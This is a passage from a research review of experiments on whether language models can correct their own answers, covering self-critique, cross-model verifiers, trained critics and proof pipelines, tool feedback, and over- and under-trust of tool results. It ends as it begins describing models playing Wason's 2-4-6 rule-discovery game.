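| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

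Accuracy rose in every row, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers and corrected at least half of the wrong ones. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 77% of its right answers but corrected a slightly larger number of wrong ones. If it had ignored its first answers and answered again with 13.5% accuracy, it would have corrected 13.5% of its wrong answers and lost 86.5% of its right ones. Its actual revisions were not much more selective. An agent that revises this way will often abandon a correct diagnosis, even though its average score improves.

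Stav and colleagues did not compare self-critique with spending the same computation on more attempts or a majority vote, a comparison in which the debate method lost its advantage. Part of the SAT gain may therefore come from extra computation. The very low corruption rates suggest that the models were also checking their answers, though easy formulas that a model solves every time would lower those rates too. The study also had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each subtask of a hard reasoning benchmark. Self-critique tended to help more on subtasks whose answers were rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

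When an answer is hard to check, revising it often does harm. Zhang ran 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions and found that accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Zhang also tested five wordings of the request to reconsider on 11 of the models, using the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral wording least. As the wording urged the model more forcefully to switch, harmful changes increased more than helpful ones.

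One remedy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide when to revise, using features such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised, and 86.0% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal questions, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy did not improve with the classifier. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on questions it had not been tuned on.

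Whether a model changes its answer also depends on the question format. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models, the strongest of them Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. In multiple choice, a wrong first pick rarely changed over five rounds. Open-ended answers changed more often, mostly for the better in early rounds and increasingly for the worse later. An agent choosing from a fixed menu of fault categories may therefore be slow to drop a wrong one. However, GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA shows that multiple choice does not always keep answers stable.

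### Finding an error and repairing it

A model may fail to correct a wrong answer because it does not notice the error or because it cannot produce a better answer. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, comparing models with people. In one task, participants saw a mathematics question, a chosen answer and four lines of reasoning, and had to pick the line that leads to that answer. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% when they reviewed their choices, while the changes for five language models ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.5.

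The models did have some ability to notice errors, since they revised their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones. To test correction alone, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer was right, but not what the right answer was. Ruling out the rejected option and guessing among the other three would correct 33% of errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%, while Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only 17% each. The weaker models often returned to the rejected answer or favoured another wrong one instead of choosing at random.

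When guessing the star rating that went with a film review, all five models moved further from the true rating on the second pass, while the average person moved closer. The wording of the second request may explain part of the models' decline, because it presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the reviser to agree or disagree. A neutral version, which asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

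Tao and colleagues also compared revision with answering again from scratch, over ten runs per model. They write that revision never did significantly better, but their results contain one exception. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without it. The scores of two newer models fell slightly on the reasoning-matching task, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.

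They explain these results with information theory. A model's first answer depends only on the question and on chance, so rereading it cannot add any information about the truth beyond what the question contains. This is correct, but it does not show that self-critique must fail. A SAT formula contains everything needed to solve it, yet models solve more formulas on a second pass because one pass does not extract all of that information. The human revisers had no outside information either. The argument is much stronger when the question lacks the necessary facts, as in the shop example.

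Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. Three models answered 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and were then asked to review their work. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%), GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%). Most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, while DeepSeek-Chat more often misread the problem or reasoned badly.

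The evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-Chat, based on only 30 errors, runs from 6% to 35% and includes the rates of both other models. Each model also classified its own errors, and a model that does not understand a mistake may well misdescribe it. If the difference is real, it has a simpler explanation. A strong model has already solved the easy problems, so its remaining errors are on problems that are hard for it. In either case, a weak model's high correction rate is a poor guide to how often a stronger model will correct its errors.

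Li reports that Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions when asked whether they were correct, yet corrected 43 when asked to check and fix them. The model probably made many of those corrections by solving the problem again, without recognising what had gone wrong.

Some results are more favourable to self-correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the written reasoning of open-weight models and let them continue. Across several datasets, the models often corrected the error within the same response, sometimes acknowledging it and sometimes continuing with the right value without comment. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this. An inserted error may be easier to catch than a natural one because it conflicts with the reasoning around it,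 whereas the steps that follow from a model's own misreading of a problem tend to be consistent with that misreading.

### Why a critic misses what the author missed

An agent that attributes slow queries to a missing index will probably do so again when it reviews its diagnosis. The same model writes and criticises the answer, so a gap in knowledge or a habitual misreading affects both steps. But a critic can also pass bad answers because it accepts most answers, and the rate of false acceptance alone does not show which cause is responsible.

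Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a large study, *Verification Mirage*, in which six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images from five datasets and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

The 56-fold figure is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A verifier that accepts 75% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones errs 15 times as often on the wrong answers, but its odds of error are 57 times as high (3 to 1, compared with 1 to 19). A verifier that approved 95% of all answers without reading them would have a ratio of 361. The 56-fold figure therefore shows a strong tilt towards approval, but does not measure shared blind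 spots.

A cross-comparison provides better evidence. Jin and colleagues took 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, without showing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the error was its own. For a verifier that accepted 60% of other models' errors, this would mean accepting between 78% and 93% of its own. The cause could be a shared blind spot or a familiar style of answer.

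Another test by Jin and colleagues suggests that the model has blind spots. They hid the proposed answer and asked the model to solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it, even though the model could not see the original answer.

The proposed remedy, MirageCheck, has the same model answer the question again. If the new answer differs from the old one, the model writes a question about a visible detail that would distinguish them. A fresh copy of the model answers only that question from the image, without seeing either candidate answer. The model then judges which candidate the observation supports. Averaged over models and datasets, this cut false acceptance from about 73% to 40%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers, rose from 55.5% to 61.2% (chance is 50%).

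In a five-round loop, ordinary self-checking lowered the models' accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. MirageCheck prevented this drop but produced almost no net correction, leaving accuracy at 41.3%. The models were small and the type of question was difficult. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

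Earlier steps in an agent's trace can also change how readily a model reports errors. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open-weight models to look for errors in mathematical solutions that people had confirmed as correct. The false-alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower when the context already contained a check and repair of an unrelated solution than when it contained an unrelated exchange of similar length. The effect appeared with all three models and all five wordings of the request.

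The models raised fewer false alarms because they had become more reluctant to report errors of any kind. They got no measurably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The change was probably beneficial for these models, which flagged between 19% and 69% of correct solutions at the start. It would be harmful for a critic that already approves too much, and an agent that has been working for an hour has many episodes of checking and repair in its trace.

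### Whether a different model does better

The cross-comparison by Jin and colleagues suggests that using a second model as the verifier can help, since each verifier accepted other models' errors less readily than its own. How much it helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

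Models from the same company or with the same design were more likely to make the same errors. So were more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing a weak critic with a strong one from another company therefore adds knowledge, but the new critic may be more likely to share the errors of the model it checks.

Some of this agreement comes from the test questions rather than from faults the models share. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two models that give the true answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which would raise agreement among the best models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that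 all 37 models tested got wrong. With random guessing, the most popular wrong option would attract about 23% of the models, but the actual shares ranged from about 23% to 100%. These figures can't be used to distinguish a faulty key from a misconception shared by all the models.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, which marked an answer right if it matched their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted errors it shared with them, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The advantage of a second model therefore comes partly from its being stronger than the first, and an agent built on the best available model has no stronger model to criticise its answers. In the study by Tao and colleagues, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models on the reasoning-matching task, broadly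 improved the other models' answers on that task.

### Trained critics and proof refinement

Most of these experiments used models with no special training in self-critique and gave them a short prompt to check their work. Training can change the result considerably. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe, in which a model answers a problem twice and earns a reward for a correct second answer, with a bonus for correcting a wrong first one. An earlier phase of training keeps the first answers close to the model's usual ones, so that it learns to revise rather than only improving its first attempt.

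Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition-style mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After training, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of this change came from a drop in the corruption rate, the share of right answers that revision made wrong, from 30% to 2%. The correction rate, the share of wrong answers that revision fixed, rose from about 10% to 15%. The trained model comfortably meets the break-even condition, but it still fails to correct 85% of its errors.

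The most impressive results come from mathematical proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025) built a loop for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A model writes a proof and improves it. The same model, given detailed instructions to act as a strict grader, then checks the proof step by step and lists errors and gaps, which the model uses to revise the proof. The loop accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times in a row.

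The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The same models earned between 21% and 38% of the marks when the best of 32 separate attempts was selected. The comparison does not control for the amount of computation, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the criticism. It does show that a capable model can usefully criticise its own proofs without any tool, which the results from 2023 gave little reason to expect.

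*DeepSeekMath-V2: Towards Self-Verifiable Mathematical Reasoning* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines training with refinement. The developers trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had graded, and a further checker to confirm that the faults the verifier reported were real. They then rewarded the proof-writing model both for good proofs and for accurate assessments of its own work, so it lost marks for calling a flawed proof complete. With many rounds of refinement, the system also solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

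These systems add several things to a plain request to reconsider. SCoRe and DeepSeekMath-V2 train the model with outside feedback from answer keys and expert grades, so it has learned from many cases in which its judgement was wrong. The proof pipelines also check each proof repeatedly, which makes them less likely to accept a wrong one as long as the checks do not all share the same misreading. They also ask the critic to identify a specific faulty step, which is easier to confirm or dismiss than an overall verdict.

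They also work on a favourable kind of problem. Everything needed to judge a proof is on the page, so a sufficiently careful reader can find any error in it. The diagnosis of the slow shop can be well reasoned and still wrong, because the facts that refute it are in a traffic log the agent has not opened. Strong self-critique might help the agent realise that it never tested the index hypothesis, but these experiments do not measure that. They also include no current frontier model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, for example, are both out of date. On at least some tasks, both scored so high at first that a second pass could add little, possibly because such models already reconsider their work before giving a first answer.

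## Experiments in which tools supply the feedback

If the agent investigating the slow shop opens the traffic log, it gets facts it could not get through self-critique. It then has to decide whether to believe them and work out what they imply. In experiments, feeding tool results back to a model led to large gains, but in many runs the model had correct evidence and still gave a wrong answer.

### Wrong answers that tools helped to correct

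Tool feedback had an early success with planning problems. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 problems it had already failed once. VAL, the exact plan checker, identified the faults in each plan, such as an action that was impossible at that moment, and GPT-4 tried again for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems (82%) and 35 of 50 Logistics problems (70%), in which trucks and aircraft deliver packages. Successful runs averaged between three and four rounds.

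All these problems started with a wrong plan, so the percentages are correction rates for the whole loop, not overall scores. GPT-4 had solved 34% of Blocksworld problems on its first attempt. If the 50 failures were typical, the loop would have raised that to about 88%, which matches the 88 out of 100 problems GPT-4 solved with VAL as critic in the self-critique study.

On Mystery Blocksworld, where the actions have misleading names, GPT-4 solved 5 of 50 problems. Although VAL's error messages were just as accurate there, GPT-4 could not use them to improve its plans without familiar words to rely on.

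Newer models can also use feedback from a tool that has no access to the right answer. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models translate logic puzzles, planning problems and questions about rules with exceptions into answer set programming, in which the programmer states the rules and a separate program, the solver, finds every solution that satisfies them. The solver ran each program and returned its output or an error message, and the model then either rewrote the program or accepted it as correct. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revision and 78.0% with it. The gain was largest for o4-mini, whose accuracy rose from 36.6% to 82.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer errors to correct and rose from 83.7% to 93.9%.

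The solver works out exactly what a program implies, but it cannot check whether the program describes the puzzle, so the model had to judge that. Of the programs each model passed, the share that gave wrong answers was 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12% for o4-mini, 14% for DeepSeek-R1 and 37% for DeepSeek-V3. These are not false-acceptance rates, which are shares of the wrong programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 989 of its 1,000 programs, and 50 of those were wrong. Only 11 runs ended without a pass, so most of its failures came from accepting a wrong program.

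Ishay and Lee also sorted the faulty programs that four of the models wrote for three sets of puzzles. Without revision, there were 610 faulty programs, of which 360 had syntax errors, so the solver could not read them. With revision, there were 258, of which 18 had syntax errors. The number with other kinds of fault fell only from 250 to 240, and the number that ran but produced a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127.

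Ishay and Lee suggest that repairing the syntax exposed hidden faults in the logic, so the loop may have corrected more faulty logic than these totals show. Even so, the solver's feedback was much better at removing syntax errors than logic errors. A syntax error produces a message that identifies the problem, but a program for the wrong puzzle still produces a solution that looks normal. The agent's mistake about the missing index is a logic error, since the command to build the index would run without an error.

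### Whether the content matters or only the verdict

A checker can improve results by giving feedback that shows the model what to change, or by rejecting bad guesses until a good one turns up. Neither of the studies above separates these two effects. The earlier experiments in which GPT-4 guessed repeatedly until a sound verifier accepted an answer show how much filtering can improve results without any critique. Valmeekam and colleagues also found, in their study of self-critique, that GPT-4's plans were about equally good whether the feedback was detailed or only marked a plan right or wrong.

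An experiment can isolate the effect of the feedback's content only if it has a comparison group with the same number of attempts and the same checker but no informative feedback. Verma (2026) ran such a comparison in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, using 378 short Python tasks and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open-weight model. After a failure, the model had up to eight more attempts, and the run ended when a program passed the tests. Only the text the model saw before each retry differed between groups.

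| What the model saw before each retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry allowed | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the real test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

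For the smallest model, the real test output seems to add 12.2 points over no retry, but it scores 6.1 points lower than simply asking again. The test output did not do significantly better than the bare notice for any of the three models.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it saw only the task. The loss was greatest where first attempts were usually poor. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, which solved 20.1% of the tasks at first, lost 13.8 points from seeing its failed program, while the 7B Qwen model lost 1.9. An agent whose trace includes its failed attempts is exposed to the same effect.

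The design lacks a condition in which the model receives the test output without the failed program. *Falsification, Not Exposure*, another 2026 study of small code models, includes this condition, so it can show whether the test output helps when the model cannot see the failed program.

Other comparisons find that the content of the feedback helps, though less than the verdict. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had three rounds of revision to produce graphs that met a list of requirements. Compared with plain retries, adding a checker raised the quality score by 0.061 when its feedback was most detailed and by 0.046 when it gave only a pass-or-fail verdict. These figures suggest that most of the benefit came from having a verdict at all, although the paper concludes that the richness of the error signal matters most.

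Informative feedback can even do harm. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) describes an audit with Verus, a program verifier, in which a model had to find a kind of evidence called a witness. Three independent attempts produced a certified witness in 59.0% of cases. A three-round loop with dummy feedback did so in 49.3%, and a loop with real feedback in 27.1%, barely more than a single attempt (26.4%). This is likely because the feedback was about correctness while the audit was about completeness, so acting on the feedback led the model away from the witness.

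Feedback content matters more when it includes something the model could not easily find itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to difficult requests and asked models to improve them, with or without a comment from a simulated user. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without a comment and 95.6% with one. Without the control group, researchers would have attributed all of Gemini's corrections to the comments, which added about nine percentage points. The comments helped the weaker model, Qwen3-8B, far more, raising its rate from 42.7% to 77.9%, because it found fewer of the errors on its own.

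The slow shop has no sound verifier, so filtering alone is not enough and the agent has to learn from the evidence. If it applied one fix after another and watched the response times, each attempt would change a live service, and a lull in traffic could make a useless fix look successful.

### Correct feedback that models fail to use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models learn from near-ideal feedback. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A filter hid the final answer from the model. The model then tried again, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to ten rounds. The study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, on nine tasks ranging from trivia to competition mathematics.

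Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback, allowing for some of the feedback being poor. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below this target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The AIME gap is imprecise because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about five to seven problems.

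To find out why errors remained, the researchers had o4-mini classify the failures of the two Claude versions on four of the tasks. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to act on clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 96% of the time.

The detail of the feedback mattered in this study. Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 AIME problems with detailed feedback and 14 when told only that its answer was wrong. But the feedback writer could pass on steps from the worked solution, which is more than a test run or a log would reveal. The verdict-only runs also used a setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible, so they were a weaker comparison than fresh, varied attempts would have been.

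In those verdict-only runs, Maverick reached only about 86% accuracy on GPQA after ten rounds. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that eliminated each rejected option would answer every question correctly by its fourth attempt. On other multiple-choice tasks, too, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why models resist feedback. Models that were more confident in their first answers, as measured by the probabilities they gave to their own words, were not more resistant. Nor was resistance higher on questions about well-known people and places, which would have appeared often in the training data, or on problems that needed more reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions were not the main cause. Making the output more random in each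 round helped little. Discarding answers that had already been rejected helped more, which shows that repetition caused part of the problem, but accuracy still fell short of the target, and the cause of the resistance remains unknown.

Since a language model wrote that feedback, some of it could have been unclear in ways the classification missed. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using tasks that a simple program can check completely. One task was to write a text with an exact number of words that also kept certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular positions, or combined limits on sentences with forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had eight revisions to fix them.

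Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Size alone did not explain the differences, as Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B scored 56.0%. Better first drafts did not explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B both revised Qwen's drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. Some models were particularly weak at turning a request into an edit. Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical response left the word count unchanged for requests ranging from cutting ten words to adding twenty.

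Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. To test whether the old drafts were contributing to the failures, the researchers took runs that had started repeating, deleted the earlier conversation, and kept only the task, the current draft and its list of violations. Llama 3.1 8B then escaped the repetition on the next step 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the gains were 49 points and 5 points. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse. Anchoring on old attempts is therefore part of the problem, but removing them does not enable a model to make the right change.

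The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that strong models can now reliably follow exact corrections on simple tasks, and that results from older models should not be applied to them. However, these tasks require no diagnosis, because the feedback specifies the fix. If the program reports that a text is twelve words too long, the model has to delete twelve words. The fast query on the idle copy does not show what to change.

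### Trusting a tool too little and too much

In these experiments the feedback was always or nearly always right, so the model's only good option was to accept it. Real tools can fail, and a working tool can run a faulty request. So when a result contradicts the model's reasoning, either could be wrong.

Models sometimes reject correct tool results. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters that write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the failed solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the result of its code, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept its own reasoning. For every model and problem set tested, at least 15% of failures were cases in which the code had produced the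 right answer and the model had ignored it. One problem was to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to a curve. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

These shares describe failed solutions, so they exclude the cases in which a model was right to ignore its code. Some distrust of the code is justified, because the Python interpreter runs a program exactly as written, and the model may have written the wrong program.

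Other experiments show the opposite error. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered tool results before 14 models saw them. In web searches, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In calculations, they changed every number the code printed by between 1% and 100%, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. They also added a false claim to document summaries written by a third tool, which was another language model.

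| Tool | Altered results adopted in the final answer | Adopted when the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The first column does not in itself show poor judgement, because people give an agent a search tool so that it can report things it does not know. The second column is more worrying. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, solved 93% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but adopted the altered result on about half of those. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the wrong answers overall, and 33% to 40% when they had known the right one.

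The models had often detected the conflict. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted the altered number in a calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated an altered search or code result included a warning to the user. In terms of the six steps, these agents noticed the discrepancy but attributed it to the wrong source.

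The way models received information also made a large difference for calculations. Six models adopted 40.2% of the altered numbers when these came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The label "tool" may not fully explain this gap, because the conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool to call. The difference was small for search results.

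Tool calls on images show a similar mix of benefit and harm. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls to tools that read text or find objects in pictures. A call changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time. The rest did not change whether the answer was right. The immediate harm therefore nearly cancelled the immediate benefit, although these percentages are shares of all calls, not of the calls that started from a wrong or a right answer. A call can also help later in a run, which this measure misses.

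The studies of mathematics and altered results tested different situations, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The mathematics models had been trained to reason at length, so they had often reached their own answer by the time the code returned one. Consistent with this explanation, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B adopted 19.2% of the altered calculations when it reasoned before answering, compared with 37.9% for the version without such reasoning. A model that has worked out its own answer can compare it with the tool's result, which helps it reject wrong results but can also lead it to dismiss correct ones.

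### Why changing the overall level of trust is not enough

An instruction to trust tools more would reduce the errors in the mathematics study and increase those in the study of altered results. An instruction to trust them less would do the reverse. Suppose that in every conflict either the tool or the model is right. Let q be the share of conflicts in which the tool is right, and t the share in which the model follows the tool. If the model's choice has nothing to do with which of them is right, the share of conflicts it resolves correctly is

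tq + (1 − t)(1 − q).

With invented figures, let the tool be right in 70% of conflicts:

| How often the model follows the tool | Ignores a correct result | Adopts a wrong result | Resolves the conflict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 80% | 14% | 24% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

Each change in t reduces one error and increases the other. With a fixed level of trust, the model does best by always following the more reliable source, but it then makes all of that source's mistakes. To reduce both errors, the model has to follow the tool more often when the tool is right than when it is wrong. If it followed 90% of the correct results and 20% of the wrong ones, it would ignore a correct result in 7% of conflicts, adopt a wrong one in 6%, and resolve the other 87% correctly.

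The experiments with instructions fit this account fairly well. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with what they already knew. Adoption of altered search results fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with genuine results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. For document summaries, adoption fell by 9.7 points and accuracy by 4.4. Calculations were an exception. The models adopted fewer altered results and lost no accuracy, probably because they could do most of the arithmetic themselves and so could tell which results were wrong.

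A test in *ToolGate* shows how easily an experiment can miss the harm done by scepticism towards tools. The agent looked at a picture that contained a certain object while a tool falsely reported that the object was absent. On average, the agent gave a probability of 0.14 that the object was visible, and an instruction to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised this to 0.46. When the report was truthful, the instruction made almost no difference (0.99 in both cases), but the truthful report always agreed with what the agent could see. The test included no cases in which the tool was right and the agent had misread the picture, which is when scepticism does harm.

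Models benefit from information about which source is right in the particular case. Xu and colleagues used the probabilities a model assigned to its own code while writing it. If these were high, the scaffold inserted a one-sentence instruction to believe the result, and if they were low, one to reconsider the code or reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tested. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the models always trusted the code, or so high that they never did.

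Models' internal activity may also contain information about a tool's reliability that the models do not use. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three open-weight models just after a calculation came back. The classifiers distinguished altered results from genuine ones almost perfectly. Yet shifting the models' activity in the direction associated with altered results gave only limited improvements, and large shifts made all three models less accurate when the results were genuine.

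An agent can also get such information by running another test. Telling agents to check conflicting results with more tool calls reduced how often they adopted altered calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%, and altered search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, with no loss of accuracy on genuine results. The larger drop for calculations makes sense because the researchers had altered every number the code printed, so a sum with a known answer would have exposed the fault. Further searches returned the same false answer and so seemed to confirm it. In the shop example, repeating the query on the idle copy would likewise do little to show whether the copy is a fair test, but comparing its size with that of the live database would help. A test suite that an agent writes from its own misunderstanding of a task has the same weakness as the repeated query.

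## Rule-discovery experiments: which tests agents choose

An agent that repeats an uninformative query learns nothing, even from accurate feedback, because it chose the wrong test. Psychologists have used a number game to study how people choose tests since 1960, and researchers have now given the game to language models. The game isolates the choice of test well because the feedback is always correct, there is no penalty for testing, and the experimenter knows both the true rule and the player's current hypothesis.

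### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students wrote more sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason said whether each set fitted. They could announce the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

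Suppose a player believes the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and tests 8-10-12. The answer is yes, which fits the player's rule but also fits "any even numbers", "numbers rising by equal steps" and the true rule. The test rules out only unusual guesses such as "numbers that add up to 12", which one student did announce, and testing 20-22-24 next would rule out almost nothing more. The slow-query log had the same limitation, since it fit both a missing index and a flood of retries.

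Now suppose the player tests 1-2-3 instead. The player expects a no but gets a yes, which rules out both "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers". A yes to 1-2-7 then rules out "rising by equal steps", and a no to 3-2-1 suggests that order matters. A no to 6-4-2, however, would not refute "even numbers rising by two", because that guess also implies a no. As Wason pointed out, when the guess is narrower than the true rule, only a yes to a set that breaks the guess can eliminate it.

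Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one announced nothing. The ratio of sets that conflicted with a student's stated ideas to sets that fitted them averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the 22 who announced a wrong rule. The successful students also ran more tests before announcing a rule, eight on average against fewer than four. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, their next set still fitted it more than half the time, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

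### How the models played

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the game for eight models. They ran three of these both with and without "thinking", a long stretch of written reasoning before each reply, and counted the two versions separately, for a total of eleven models. The test set had 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd", "descending" and "contains a prime". Each of 20 starting triples fitted four of the rules, and each model played a separate game for each matching triple and rule, 80 in all. In each of up to 45 turns per game, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed a triple, and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. It got no feedback on the guess itself.

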